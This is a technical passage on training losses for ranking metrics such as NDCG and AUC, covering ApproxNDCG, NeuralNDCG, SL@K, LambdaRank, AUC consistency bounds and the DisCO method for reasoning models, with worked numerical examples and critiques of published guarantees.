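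Grover and colleagues add independent Gumbel noise to the scores. Sorting the noisy scores would give an exact sample from the Plackett–Luce distribution, but they replace the sort with NeuralSort, a soft sort, so that the gradient can flow through the sampled list. This avoids the high variance of the score-function estimator, but the gradient is that of a smoothed objective. In their ranking experiments, Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski got similar results from NeuralSort with and without the noise, so they kept the simpler version without it.

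## Losses that approximate NDCG: the case for training on the metric itself

A developer can use soft ranks and soft permutation matrices to train a search engine on a smoothed version of NDCG. Supporters of this approach argue that a loss only loosely tied to NDCG trains the model to correct errors that NDCG ignores, and that a sufficiently accurate approximation removes this mismatch.

### Errors that do not affect the metric

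*Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (Burges, Ragno and Le, 2006) illustrates the mismatch between loss and metric with a search that returns $n$ pages, two of them relevant. The metric depends only on whether the top result is relevant, while training minimises a smooth count of misordered pairs. If the relevant pages are first and last, the metric is perfect but $n-2$ pairs are misordered. Moving them to second and third leaves only two misordered pairs but gives the metric its worst value. With 100 results, training could therefore cut the misordered pairs from 98 to 2 while putting an irrelevant page at the top.

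*From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) gives a similar example for NDCG. Two relevant pages, ranked first and fifteenth, produce 13 pairwise errors. Moving the first page down three places and the other up five reduces the errors to 11, but it also lowers NDCG from 0.766 to 0.441, because NDCG gives the most weight to the top of the list.

A cutoff reduces the number of ranking errors that affect NDCG. *Direct Optimization of Ranking Measures* (2007) points out that NDCG@10 hardly depends on the exact scores of very irrelevant pages, as long as those pages stay out of the top ten. A model that could order every pair correctly would do well on both the pairwise loss and NDCG. Real models can represent only some of the possible scoring functions, so improving one part of the list often worsens another. Given that tradeoff, Burges and colleagues would rather lift a relevant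 page from second place to first than lift one from the bottom of the list.

### What an accurate approximation guarantees

The formal argument comes from Qin, Liu and Li (2008), in *A General Approximation Framework for Direct Optimization of Information Retrieval Measures*, the technical report behind their 2010 journal article. Let $M(f)$ be the expected metric of a scorer $f$ over all queries, and $M_m(f)$ its average over $m$ training queries. Let $f^*$ be the best scorer the model can represent, judged by $M$, and $f_m$ the best judged by $M_m$. Since $f_m$ does at least as well as $f^*$ on the training queries,

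$$\begin{aligned}M(f^*)-M(f_m)&\le\big[M(f^*)-M_m(f^*)\big]+\big[M_m(f_m)-M(f_m)\big]\\&\le 2\sup_f\big|M(f)-M_m(f)\big|\end{aligned}$$

The last term is twice the largest difference between training and expected performance among the scorers the model can represent. It tends to zero as $m$ grows if the metric is bounded, as NDCG is, and the set of scorers is not too complex. Qin and colleagues conclude that no other ranking method can beat direct optimisation in the large-sample limit. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski cite this result as a reason to bring the loss closer to the metric.

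In practice, training maximises a smoothed metric $\hat M_m$. If $\hat f$ is the scorer that maximises it, the bound gains a second term:

$$M(f^*)-M(\hat f)\le 2\sup_f\big|M(f)-M_m(f)\big|+2\sup_f\big|M_m(f)-\hat M_m(f)\big|$$

More data shrinks the first term, and a closer approximation shrinks the second. If both go to zero, the only gap left between the loss and the metric comes from what the model cannot represent.

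The guarantee rules out a better method in the limit, but another loss could do equally well. Qin and colleagues leave open whether training on a metric is always the best way to raise it, and later experiments in *New Insights into Metric Optimization for Ranking-based Recommendation* (Li, Urbano and Hanjalic, 2021) challenged the assumption that it is. The proof also assumes that training finds $\hat f$, but smoothed ranking metrics are not convex, so gradient methods can stop at a local optimum.

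The second term can also stay large however much data there is. Multiplying all of a linear scorer's scores by a tiny positive number leaves NDCG unchanged but moves every soft rank towards the middle of the list, so at a fixed temperature some scorers have a large approximation error. The proof needs the approximation to be accurate only at $f^*$ and $\hat f$. Multiplying the scores of $f^*$ by a large number makes it accurate at $f^*$, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is accurate at $\hat f$.

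### ApproxNDCG

Qin and colleagues begin by rewriting NDCG. The usual formula adds up the positions in the list, and the item at each position changes during training. They add up the items instead. With $y_i$ for the relevance label of item $i$, $r_i$ for its rank and $Z$ for the largest possible DCG,

$$\mathrm{NDCG}=\frac1Z\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2^{y_i}-1}{\log_2(1+r_i)}$$

The labels are now fixed, so only the rank jumps. ApproxNDCG replaces it with $\tilde r_i$, the soft rank built from sigmoids:

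$$\mathrm{ApproxNDCG}=\frac1Z\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2^{y_i}-1}{\log_2(1+\tilde r_i)}$$

The three pages have scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.3 and labels of 3, 0 and 1, so their true NDCG is 0.983. The last column below gives the slope of ApproxNDCG with respect to the first page's score.

| $\tau$ | Soft rank of first page | Soft rank of third page | ApproxNDCG | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 2.68 | 0.727 | 0.10 |
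| 0.05 | 1.12 | 3.00 | 0.912 | 1.12 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.983 | 0.003 |

At $\tau=0.01$ the approximation is almost exact, but the slope is nearly zero. This is because the gap of 0.1 between the first two scores is ten times the temperature, and the sigmoid is almost flat that far from a tie. A low temperature gives a strong gradient only to pairs with nearly equal scores. Qin and colleagues used validation data to choose the temperature from eight values between 0.1 and about 0.003.

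They also bound the error. If $\delta$ is the smallest gap between any two scores and $\varepsilon$ the largest error in any soft rank, then

$$\varepsilon<\frac{n-1}{e^{\delta/\tau}+1},\qquad \big|\mathrm{ApproxNDCG}-\mathrm{NDCG}\big|<\frac{\varepsilon}{2\ln 2}$$

For the three pages at $\tau=0.05$, these bounds guarantee an error below 0.17, and the actual error is 0.07. The first bound is weaker for longer lists because they have more items and usually smaller gaps between scores.

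NDCG@$k$ needs another approximation, because whether an item ranks in the top $k$ also changes abruptly. Qin and colleagues smooth such conditions with a second sigmoid, applied to the soft ranks. They tested this on average precision, which also compares ranks but uses binary relevance labels. During training on a web-search dataset, the smoothed value stayed within 0.05 of the true one on average, and within 0.02 at $\tau=0.01$.

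Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski object that errors compound when one approximation feeds into another, and that the sigmoid's gradient can vanish. *Optimize What You Evaluate With* (2020) likewise attributes errors in the smoothed metric to inaccurate soft ranks. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) suggests that accumulated error and vanishing gradients may explain why ApproxNDCG did poorly when used to train language models.

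### NeuralNDCG

Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski smooth the sort itself. NeuralSort's original training loss compared its soft permutation matrix with the correct permutation. Search data rarely has a single correct permutation, since any order of two equally relevant pages is right. NeuralNDCG therefore uses the matrix $\hat P$ to sort the gains, and then applies the discounts as usual:

$$\mathrm{NeuralNDCG@}k=\frac{1}{Z_k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\big(\operatorname{scale}(\hat P)\,g\big)_j}{\log_2(1+j)},\qquad g_i=2^{y_i}-1$$

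Here $Z_k$ is the largest possible DCG@$k$, and "scale" stands for Sinkhorn scaling. The gain at each position is then a weighted average of the pages' gains.

The matrix needs Sinkhorn scaling because a model could otherwise raise its smoothed NDCG by changing the sum of the softly sorted gains, without improving the order. The three pages have gains of 7, 0 and 1, which add up to 8. At $\tau=1$, NeuralSort gives the first page too much total weight, so the softly sorted gains add up to 8.28.

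| $\tau=1$ | Gain in 1st place | 2nd | 3rd | Total | NeuralNDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sort | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0.983 |
| Without scaling | 3.66 | 3.10 | 1.51 | 8.28 | 0.836 |
| With scaling | 3.69 | 2.98 | 1.33 | 8.00 | 0.817 |

In this case, scaling moves the value slightly further from NDCG. It corrects the total weight given to each document's gain, and the remaining error comes from the temperature. NeuralNDCG approaches NDCG as the temperature approaches zero, but Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski note that the gradients then vary more.

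The cutoff needs no further smoothing because the sum stops after position $k$. A transposed version averages the discounts for each page instead of the gains for each position, and sets the discounts beyond $k$ to zero. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski treat it as a separate loss, but once the scaling has converged, both versions add the same products in a different order and give the same number.

### SL@K and the cutoff

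Recommender systems choose a few items from thousands, so sorting the whole catalogue for every user during training takes a lot of computation. Their data usually records only whether a user interacted with an item, which makes every gain 0 or 1. They are commonly trained with the softmax loss, the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of each item the user interacted with (a positive). This loss is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of NDCG, but it has no cutoff.

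*Breaking the Top-K Barrier* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a list with a higher NDCG can have a lower NDCG@$K$. Suppose one list has its three positives at ranks 1, 6 and 7, and another has them at ranks 2, 3 and 20. The first has the higher NDCG (0.793 against 0.638), but the second has the higher NDCG@5 (0.531 against 0.469).

Their loss, SL@K, replaces the condition on an item's rank with a condition on its score. For each user there is a threshold $\beta$, the score of the item in position $K$. An item is in the top $K$ exactly when its score is at least $\beta$. Call the positives in the top $K$ hits, and let $H$ be their number. If there is at least one hit,

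$$\begin{aligned}-\ln\mathrm{DCG@}K&=-\ln\sum_{\text{hits}}\frac{1}{\log_2(1+r_i)}\\&\le-\ln\sum_{\text{hits}}\frac1{r_i}\\&\le\frac1H\sum_{\text{hits}}\ln r_i-\ln H\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality holds because $\log_2(1+r)\le r$ for every rank $r$. The second is Jensen's inequality: the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Together, these steps take the rank out of the denominator, where errors in estimating it would do more harm.

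The rank is the number of items that score at least as high as item $i$, including $i$ itself. Each such item contributes at least 1 to a sum of exponentials of score differences, so that sum is never smaller than the rank. Yang and colleagues replace the rank with this sum and the threshold condition with a sigmoid:

$$L_{\mathrm{SL@}K}=\sum_{i\in\text{positives}}\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i-\beta}{\tau_w}\right)\ln\sum_{j}e^{(s_j-s_i)/\tau_d}$$

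The logarithm is the ordinary softmax loss for one positive. The sigmoid gives more weight to positives near or above the threshold, where NDCG@$K$ can change.

Yang and colleagues prove that this loss is an upper bound on $-\ln\mathrm{DCG@}K$ when there are at least two hits. Their proof requires this condition because the sigmoid can give a hit a weight as low as one half. With two or more hits, the factor $1/H$ in the derivation is also at most one half, so the bound holds. With a single hit, they prove only that the loss is an upper bound on half of $-\ln\mathrm{DCG@}K$.

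The bound leaves considerable slack, though they call it tight. If positives fill the top five places, $-\ln\mathrm{DCG@}5$ is −1.08, while the loss is at least 2.39. Unlike ApproxNDCG and NeuralNDCG, SL@K doesn't approach the metric as its temperatures shrink. It relates to NDCG@$K$ through the bound and its emphasis on the top of the list.

The threshold changes as the model learns, so the program estimates it from a sample of $N$ items. Yang and colleagues prove that the chance of an error larger than a chosen size falls exponentially with $N$. But for the top 20 of 8,360 items and a sample of 1,000, their bound on that probability is about 3.95, and a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. Getting it below 1 would take about 121,000 samples. Yang and colleagues get better estimates by keeping all of a user's positives and sampling only the other items. On a dataset with 8,360 items, the estimated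 thresholds were off by 0.06 on average.

### LambdaRank

Burges and colleagues took a different approach in 2006. Gradient descent uses only the gradient of a loss, not its value, so they sorted the items by score and specified directly how hard to push each score up or down, without writing down the loss itself.

They started from RankNet, which trains on the pairwise logistic loss. For a pair in which item $i$ is more relevant than item $j$, RankNet raises $s_i$ and lowers $s_j$ by the same amount, $1/(1+e^{s_i-s_j})$. LambdaRank multiplies this push by the change in NDCG that would result from swapping the two items and leaving the rest of the list alone:

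$$\lambda_{ij}=\frac{|\Delta\mathrm{NDCG}_{ij}|}{1+e^{s_i-s_j}},\qquad |\Delta\mathrm{NDCG}_{ij}|=\frac{|2^{y_i}-2^{y_j}|}{Z}\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+r_i)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+r_j)}\right|$$

The weight uses exact ranks, so this method needs no soft sort. The table shows the pushes for the three pages.

| Pair, more relevant page first | Score difference | RankNet push | NDCG change from swap | LambdaRank push |
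|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.339 | 0.161 |
| First and third | 1.7 | 0.154 | 0.393 | 0.061 |
| Third and second | −1.6 | 0.832 | 0.017 | 0.014 |

RankNet pushes hardest on the only misordered pair, although correcting it would raise NDCG by just 0.017. In total, it pushes the third page up by 0.68, more than the 0.63 for the first page. LambdaRank mainly acts to keep the first page on top, pushing it up by 0.22 and the third page down by 0.05.

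Burges and colleagues found this rule by writing ten candidates with NDCG in mind, testing them on web-search data, and keeping the one that did best on the validation set.

They also gave a test for whether a set of pushes is the gradient of some loss. For any two items, the effect of the first item's score on the push on the second must equal the effect of the second item's score on the push on the first. LambdaRank passes this test as long as the order of the list stays the same, and its loss is then the pairwise logistic loss with each pair weighted by its NDCG change. But the weights jump whenever two items swap. In the three-page example, the weighted losses on the two sides of a tie between the first two pages differ by an amount that depends on the third page's score. Adding a constant to each loss can't remove a difference that varies, so no continuous loss has LambdaRank's pushes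 as its gradient everywhere.

The early evidence that LambdaRank maximises NDCG was therefore empirical. Yue and Burges (2007), in *On Using Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation for IR Measures*, also studied when one can estimate the metric's missing gradient numerically. Burges later described how to test a trained model by changing its parameters slightly in many random directions and checking that NDCG, averaged over many queries, always falls. If it falls in all 459 directions tested, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions would raise it. This can support the claim that the model is at a local maximum, but a much better model may exist elsewhere.

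### What the LambdaLoss analysis proved

Twelve years after LambdaRank appeared, Wang, Li and colleagues proposed a loss for it in *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization* (2018). They treat the order of the list as a hidden variable in a probability model. Following the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, they alternate between sorting the items by their current scores and refitting the model to the weighted logistic loss with those ranks held fixed, as LambdaRank does.

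They then worked out how this loss relates to NDCG. Write $G_i=(2^{y_i}-1)/Z$ for the normalised gain of the item at rank $i$, and $D_i=\log_2(1+i)$. The discounts cost the list

$$\sum_i G_i\left(1-\frac1{D_i}\right)\ \le\ \sum_i G_i\sum_{j<i}\left(\frac1{D_j}-\frac1{D_i}\right)$$

The left side is lowest when NDCG is highest. The right side is never smaller than the left, because its inner sum includes the term for $j=1$, which equals the whole bracket on the left. Replacing each comparison of scores with a logistic curve then gives LambdaRank's loss plus terms that depend only on the current order, and this total is therefore an upper bound on the left side.

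Wang and colleagues call this bound coarse. For a relevant item in tenth place, the bracket on the left is 0.71 and the inner sum on the right is 1.65, before the logistic curve adds more slack. They also derive a tighter loss, NDCG-Loss2, whose weights depend on how many places separate the two items. Its inner sum equals the bracket on the left, so only the logistic curve adds slack. NDCG-Loss2 overfitted in some of their experiments, and they got better results by combining it with LambdaRank's weights.

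The analysis does not prove that the scorer with the lowest loss has the highest NDCG, because the bound is coarse. The extra terms also change whenever the order changes, so reducing the loss in one refitting step may not reduce the bound for the new order. Wang and colleagues cite EM to argue that training converges to a local minimum, but the standard EM guarantee covers a refitting step that includes the probability of the hidden order, and their step omits this probability. They do show that NDCG@5 levelled off as training continued.

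Wang and colleagues describe LambdaMART, the version of LambdaRank built on decision trees, as using a heuristic because it adds each new tree to the existing ones instead of refitting the whole model. For NDCG@$K$, Wang and colleagues drop every pair with neither item in the top $K$. In *On Optimizing Top-𝐾 Metrics for Neural Ranking Models* (2022), Jagerman, Qin and colleagues call this an "unsound heuristic" and derive theoretically sound replacements. Computing exact ranks is also slow. On a catalogue of about 8,000 items, Yang and colleagues found that a LambdaLoss method for NDCG@$K$ took about 60 times as long as the softmax loss. They also found that 5% of the training samples contributed more than 90% of the LambdaLoss method's gradient, compared with less than 15% for SL@K.

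### LambdaRank for rank correlation

LambdaRank is still in standard use. XGBoost, a widely used library for decision-tree models, defaults to an NDCG objective based on LambdaMART for ranking. Finance has a similar mismatch between loss and metric. Investors often judge a model of stock returns by its Rank IC, the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between the predicted and actual rankings of the stocks, but the models usually train on squared error in the predicted returns. In May 2026, Lin, Su and Yang added an objective for Rank IC to XGBoost in *LambdaRankIC*.

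NDCG is a poor substitute because it emphasises the top of the list, while Rank IC gives all parts of the ranking equal importance. For $n$ stocks with predicted ranks $r_i$ and actual ranks $a_i$, swapping two stocks in the predicted ranking changes the correlation by

$$|\Delta\rho_{ij}|=\frac{12\,|r_i-r_j|\,|a_i-a_j|}{n(n^2-1)}$$

This follows because $\rho$ depends on the predicted ranks only through the sum of the products $r_ia_i$, and a swap changes two of those products. LambdaRankIC weights each pair's logistic gradient by the result.

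Lin and colleagues use the LambdaLoss framework to prove that their loss is an upper bound on $1-\rho$. The quantity $1-\rho$ equals a count of misordered pairs, each weighted in proportion to the gap between its actual ranks. Replacing each pair's 0-or-1 count with a logistic curve gives a simpler loss, which is a continuous, convex upper bound with fixed weights. LambdaRankIC then multiplies each term by the gap between the pair's predicted ranks, which ranges from 1 to $n-1$. This makes the final loss a looser bound than the simpler one, by a factor of up to 499 for some pairs in a list of 500 stocks. Evidence that the swap weights improve on the simpler loss therefore has to come from experiments.

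## Pairwise losses for AUC and what they guarantee

A smoothed metric stays close to the original metric, but at a fixed temperature, the scorer that optimises it may not optimise the original. A loss is consistent if the scorer that minimises it also has the best metric value, whatever shape the loss takes elsewhere. For AUC, minimising any of several simple pairwise losses provably maximises the metric. These losses are also convex in the scores, so any local minimum with respect to the scores is global.

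### Consistency and calibration inequalities

Labels are often noisy. Two patients with identical scans may have different diagnoses, so no scorer can order every pair correctly. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an item with features $x$ is positive. Ranking items by $\eta$ gives the highest possible AUC, $\mathrm{AUC}^*$. Let $L(s)$ be the expected loss of scorer $s$ on a random positive–negative pair, and let $L^*$ be the infimum of $L(s)$ over all scorers.

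Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, call a loss consistent with AUC if, for every distribution of the data and every sequence of scorers $s_1,s_2,\dots$,

$$L(s_t)\to L^*\quad\text{implies}\quad \mathrm{AUC}(s_t)\to\mathrm{AUC}^*$$

This is a statement about a limit, and real training stops short of it. A calibration inequality, or regret bound, covers the scorers on the way. It bounds the shortfall in the metric by a function of the excess loss that goes to zero with it. For the logistic loss, Gao and Zhou prove

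$$\mathrm{AUC}^*-\mathrm{AUC}(s)\le 2\sqrt{L(s)-L^*}$$

The square root makes this guarantee weak in practice. An excess loss of 0.01 allows a shortfall of up to 0.2, and guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.01 requires an excess below 0.000025. Developers also can't measure the excess directly, since they don't know $L^*$ when labels are noisy.

If the features determine the label, so that $\eta$ is always 0 or 1, then $L^*$ is zero and the shortfall is at most $L(s)/\ln 2$, a linear bound. An excess of 0.01 then allows a shortfall of only 0.014.

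### Which losses qualify

A pairwise loss replaces each comparison in the AUC formula with a function $\varphi$ of the margin:

$$\hat L(s)=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\varphi\big(s(x_i^+)-s(x_j^-)\big)$$

Gao and Zhou prove that the loss is consistent if $\varphi$ is convex, differentiable and non-increasing, with a negative slope at zero. The table compares common choices with the count of misordered pairs, which they replace.

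| Function | $\varphi(m)$ | Value at $m=3$ | Value at $m=-3$ | Meets the four conditions | Consistent with AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misordered pair | 1 if $m<0$ | 0 | 1 | | |
| Logistic | $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ | 0.05 | 3.05 | yes | yes |
| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | 0.05 | 20.1 | yes | yes |
| Squared hinge | $\max(0,1-m)^2$ | 0 | 16 | yes | yes |
| Squared | $(1-m)^2$ | 4 | 16 | no, rises beyond 1 | yes |
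| Hinge | $\max(0,1-m)$ | 0 | 4 | no, corner at 1 | no |
| Absolute | $\lvert 1-m\rvert$ | 2 | 4 | no | no |
| Linear | $-m$ | −3 | 3 | yes | no |

A pairwise loss's resemblance to the metric is a poor guide to whether it is consistent with AUC. The hinge loss is inconsistent, even though it is exactly zero for a correctly ordered pair with a comfortable margin, as the metric's error count is. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2013) proved in *One-Pass AUC Optimization* that the squared loss is consistent, although it penalizes a correctly ordered pair with a margin of 3 as much as the hinge loss penalizes a pair that is wrong by 3. The squared loss's place in the table also shows that the four conditions are not necessary, although Yang and Ying describe them as necessary.

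The proof uses the fact that, at the minimum, the upward push on each item's score from pairs in which the item is positive equals the downward push from pairs in which it is negative. If one item is more likely to be positive than another but scores no higher, its upward push is stronger and its downward push weaker than the other's, so the two pushes cannot be equal for both items. The loss's negative slope at zero ensures that the pushes don't vanish when two items tie.

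This argument assumes that some scorer minimizes the loss. The linear loss meets all four stated conditions but has no minimum. If the loss is negative, multiplying every score by ten makes it ten times as negative without changing the ranking. The theorem therefore needs a further condition, such as a lower bound on the loss, to exclude the linear loss.

### Why the hinge loss fails

The hinge loss penalises every misordered pair, and for any single pair of items with noisy labels, the margin that minimises the expected loss has the right sign. Gao and Zhou's counterexample needs three items. Three equally common kinds of item that are positive with probability 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 satisfy their conditions.

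For each pair of kinds, the hinge loss is lowest when the likelier one scores exactly 1 higher. Three scores cannot all be 1 apart, so no set of scores minimizes the loss for every pair. The overall loss is lowest when the first two kinds have the same score.

| Scores of the three kinds | Hinge loss | Logistic loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.777 | 0.637 | 0.612 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.786 | 0.650 | 0.634 |
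| −0.41, 0, 0.85 | 0.786 | 0.631 | 0.634 |

The first row is the hinge loss's minimum over all possible scores, so more data would not help. The tie remains because the third kind scores exactly 1 above the other two, which puts the difference at the corner of the hinge. The slope there jumps from −1 to 0, and any value in between can satisfy the condition for a minimum, so two unequal items can have the same score. A similar example rules out the absolute loss, whose minimum ties the two most likely kinds.

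The scores in the last row minimize the logistic loss. They are the log-odds, $\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, and their differences are the best margins for all three pairs at once.

Rounding off the hinge's corner, however slightly, makes the loss consistent. But as the rounding shrinks, the minimum moves towards the tie, so the gap that puts the first two kinds in the right order shrinks too. A consistent loss can therefore still need a lot of data and precise optimisation to get the order right. With noise-free labels, even the plain hinge loss is consistent, and Gao and Zhou prove a linear bound for it.

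### How far the guarantee reaches

The first row of that table has the lower logistic loss, but the second has the better AUC, so a developer choosing between only those two scorers by loss would pick the wrong one. The same thing happened with scorers A and B in the earlier example with one positive and ten negatives. Neither case contradicts the theorem, which concerns the minimum over all possible scoring functions. Training over all of them could reach a loss near zero and an AUC of 1 on the ten-negative example.

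A real model class contains more than two scorers but not every possible one. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Ranking with Abstention*, object that consistency applies only to the class of all functions, and they prove that this limitation matters for linear models and neural networks with bounded weights. Any calibration inequality that holds for such a class on all data must allow a shortfall of at least one half, even when the excess loss is zero.

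When a positive and a negative item are nearly identical, a scorer can have close to the lowest possible pairwise loss but a much lower AUC than the best scorer. Suppose the two items differ by 0.01 in a single feature and the scorer's weight can be at most 1. The margin then cannot exceed 0.01. The best scorer has an AUC of 1 and a logistic loss of 0.688, while a scorer that gives both items zero has an AUC of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693. Moving the items closer together shrinks the difference in loss towards zero, but the difference in AUC stays at 0.5.

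Mao and colleagues recover useful bounds by letting the scorer abstain, for a small penalty, from ordering pairs whose features lie close together. Their experiment suggests that the worst case is far from typical. They trained an image network with the exponential loss to order CIFAR-10 pictures by class number, and it misordered 8.33% of test pairs. Their figures imply that the error rate was about 11% for the closest 7% of pairs and about 8% for the rest.

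Losses applied to one example at a time can also be consistent for AUC. The ordinary logistic loss is minimized by the log-odds, which sort the items by $\eta$. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) gives AUC bounds for this loss and for the single-example exponential, squared and squared hinge losses. For restricted classes of model, *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) bounds the excess pairwise loss by the excess single-example loss, but getting from pairwise loss to AUC requires a further bound.

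Gao and Zhou likewise show that AdaBoost, which trains on single examples, and RankBoost, which trains on pairs, both optimise AUC and accuracy in the limit of infinite data. Their bound from the single-example exponential loss to AUC has $p(1-p)$ in the denominator, where $p$ is the share of positives, so the bound is looser when positives are rare. This is one reason to expect pairwise losses to help on imbalanced data, but it needs to be tested experimentally.

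### Training without forming pairs

The number of pairs is the product of the two class sizes. A melanoma dataset from the competition site Kaggle has 584 malignant images among 33,126, which makes 19 million pairs. Sampling small batches avoids computing the loss over all of them, but if 1% of examples are positive, a random batch of 32 has no positives, and so no pairs, 72% of the time.

The squared loss avoids the problem. Let $s_+$ and $s_-$ be the scores of a random positive and a random negative, with means $a$ and $b$. The quantity $1-s_++s_-$ has mean $1-a+b$, and its variance is the sum of the two variances, so

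$$\mathbb E\big[(1-s_++s_-)^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}(s_+)+\operatorname{Var}(s_-)+(1-a+b)^2$$

The right-hand side no longer involves pairs. Gao, Jin and colleagues used this to train linear models in a single pass over the data, storing only running means and covariances. With $d$ features, this takes memory proportional to $d^2$, regardless of the number of examples.

A deep network needs one more step. The gradient of $(1-a+b)^2$ is a product of averages, which a single example cannot estimate without bias. In 2016 Ying, Wen and Lyu removed the square by using the identity $u^2=\max_\alpha(2\alpha u-\alpha^2)$, where the maximum is at $\alpha=u$. Treating $a$ and $b$ as free variables as well gives a min-max problem:

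$$\min_{w,a,b}\ \max_{\alpha}\ \ \mathbb E\big[(s_+-a)^2\big]+\mathbb E\big[(s_--b)^2\big]+2\alpha\big(1-\mathbb E[s_+]+\mathbb E[s_-]\big)-\alpha^2$$

Every term is now an average over single examples. Each step uses one example or a small batch to update $w$, $a$ and $b$ by gradient descent and $\alpha$ by gradient ascent.

*Stochastic AUC Maximization with Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2019) extended this method from linear models to deep networks, where the problem is no longer convex in the parameters. Its proof of fast convergence assumes that the gradient is small only where the loss is near its minimum. Other researchers have proved this assumption for some simple or very wide networks, but not for deep networks in general.

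### The AUC margin loss and medical images

Once a positive outscores a negative by more than 1, the gradient of the squared loss pushes the two scores back together. *Large-scale Robust Deep AUC Maximization* (Yuan, Yan and colleagues, 2020) shows that easy examples can therefore make a model worse, and that mislabelled examples can pull it strongly in the wrong direction. The paper's AUC margin loss keeps the two variance terms but replaces the last term with $\max(0,\,c-a+b)^2$, which is zero once the mean positive score exceeds the mean negative score by a chosen margin $c$. In the min-max problem, this amounts to replacing 1 with $c$ and requiring $\alpha\ge 0$.

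With noisy labels and no limit on the scoring function, the new loss with $c=1$ has the same minimum as the squared loss, because the average gap there is below 1 and the two terms are equal. Other values of $c$ only rescale the scores. Any advantage of the margin loss must therefore come from how training proceeds or from limits on the model and its scores. For example, Yuan and colleagues normalised the scores in each batch on their benchmark datasets, so the network could not rescale them to match $c$.

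They compared the losses on the melanoma images and on standard image datasets with most positives removed, leaving 1%. The table gives test AUC.

| Dataset | Network | Cross-entropy | Squared AUC loss | AUC margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | DenseNet-121 | 0.718 | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 0.698 | 0.745 | 0.760 |
| STL-10 | DenseNet-121 | 0.641 | 0.669 | 0.703 |
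| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 0.588 | 0.607 | 0.614 |
| Melanoma | EfficientNet-B5 | 0.929 | 0.933 | 0.936 |

Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, is the single-example logistic loss in these two-class tasks. It is consistent with AUC in the limit, but it performs much worse than AUC losses when positives are scarce. On three of the four benchmark datasets, most of the gain comes from switching from cross-entropy to an AUC loss. The margin adds less, and on the cats and dogs dataset its advantage is smaller than the variation between runs.

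In August 2020 Yuan and colleagues also took first place in CheXpert, a Stanford competition to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. Their ensemble of networks trained with the margin loss reached a mean AUC of 0.9305 on 500 patients. The organisers' baseline reached 0.9065, and the runner-up, trained with cross-entropy, reached 0.9299. The lead of 0.0006 over the runner-up is too small to show that the margin loss caused it. In the melanoma competition, the team's ensemble came 33rd out of 3,314, with an AUC of 0.9438 against the winner's 0.9490.

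Training on the AUC loss from the start worked poorly on the difficult medical images. Yuan and colleagues first trained with cross-entropy, then reset the last layer and retrained the whole network on the margin loss. They conjecture that the earlier layers learn better features with cross-entropy.

### Partial AUC

A model can have a high AUC and still rank a wrong answer first. *DisCO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with one right answer to a question and 100 wrong ones. One wrong answer scores 0.9, the right answer scores 0.5, and the other 99 wrong answers score 0.001. These scores give an AUC of 0.99.

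Partial AUC counts only part of the ROC curve. The one-way version usually caps the false positive rate, which suits a screening test that can afford few false alarms. It compares the positives with only the $k$ highest-scoring negatives. Dividing by the number of comparisons gives a value between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{pAUC}_k(s)=\frac{1}{n_+\,k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }k\text{ negatives}}\mathbb 1\big[s(x_i^+)>s(x_j^-)\big]$$

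In the example, it is 0.8 for $k=5$ and 0 for $k=1$. The two-way version also sets a minimum true positive rate, so it compares the lowest-scoring positives with the highest-scoring negatives.

Replacing the comparison with a pairwise loss isn't enough to make this easy to train on, because the set of top negatives changes as the scores change. Li and colleagues use a smooth version that gives every negative some weight. For a right answer with score $s_+$ and wrong answers with scores $s_-$, the loss is

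$$\tau\ln\,\mathbb E\Big[e^{(s_--s_+)/\tau}\Big]$$

A high temperature $\tau$ weights all wrong answers about equally, which gives an ordinary pairwise loss, while a low temperature concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring wrong answers. In the example with 100 wrong answers, the one that scores 0.9 receives 2.4% of the gradient at $\tau=1$ and 98.8% at $\tau=0.1$.

### AUC losses for reasoning models

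Li and colleagues developed this loss to train language models on mathematical reasoning. The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1 model. GRPO samples several answers to each question, rewards right answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0, and raises the probability of answers whose reward is above the group's average. Li and colleagues showed that GRPO's objective for each question is the average difference in score between right and wrong answers, multiplied by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of right answers. A question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time therefore gets a fifth of the weight of one that it gets right half the time.

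Their method, DisCO, drops this weight, uses the partial AUC loss, and changes how training limits each update. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, DisCO averaged 53.3% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. With 7 billion parameters, DisCO averaged up to 62.7%, compared with 59.2% for GRPO. These figures are from the best of several checkpoints for each method.

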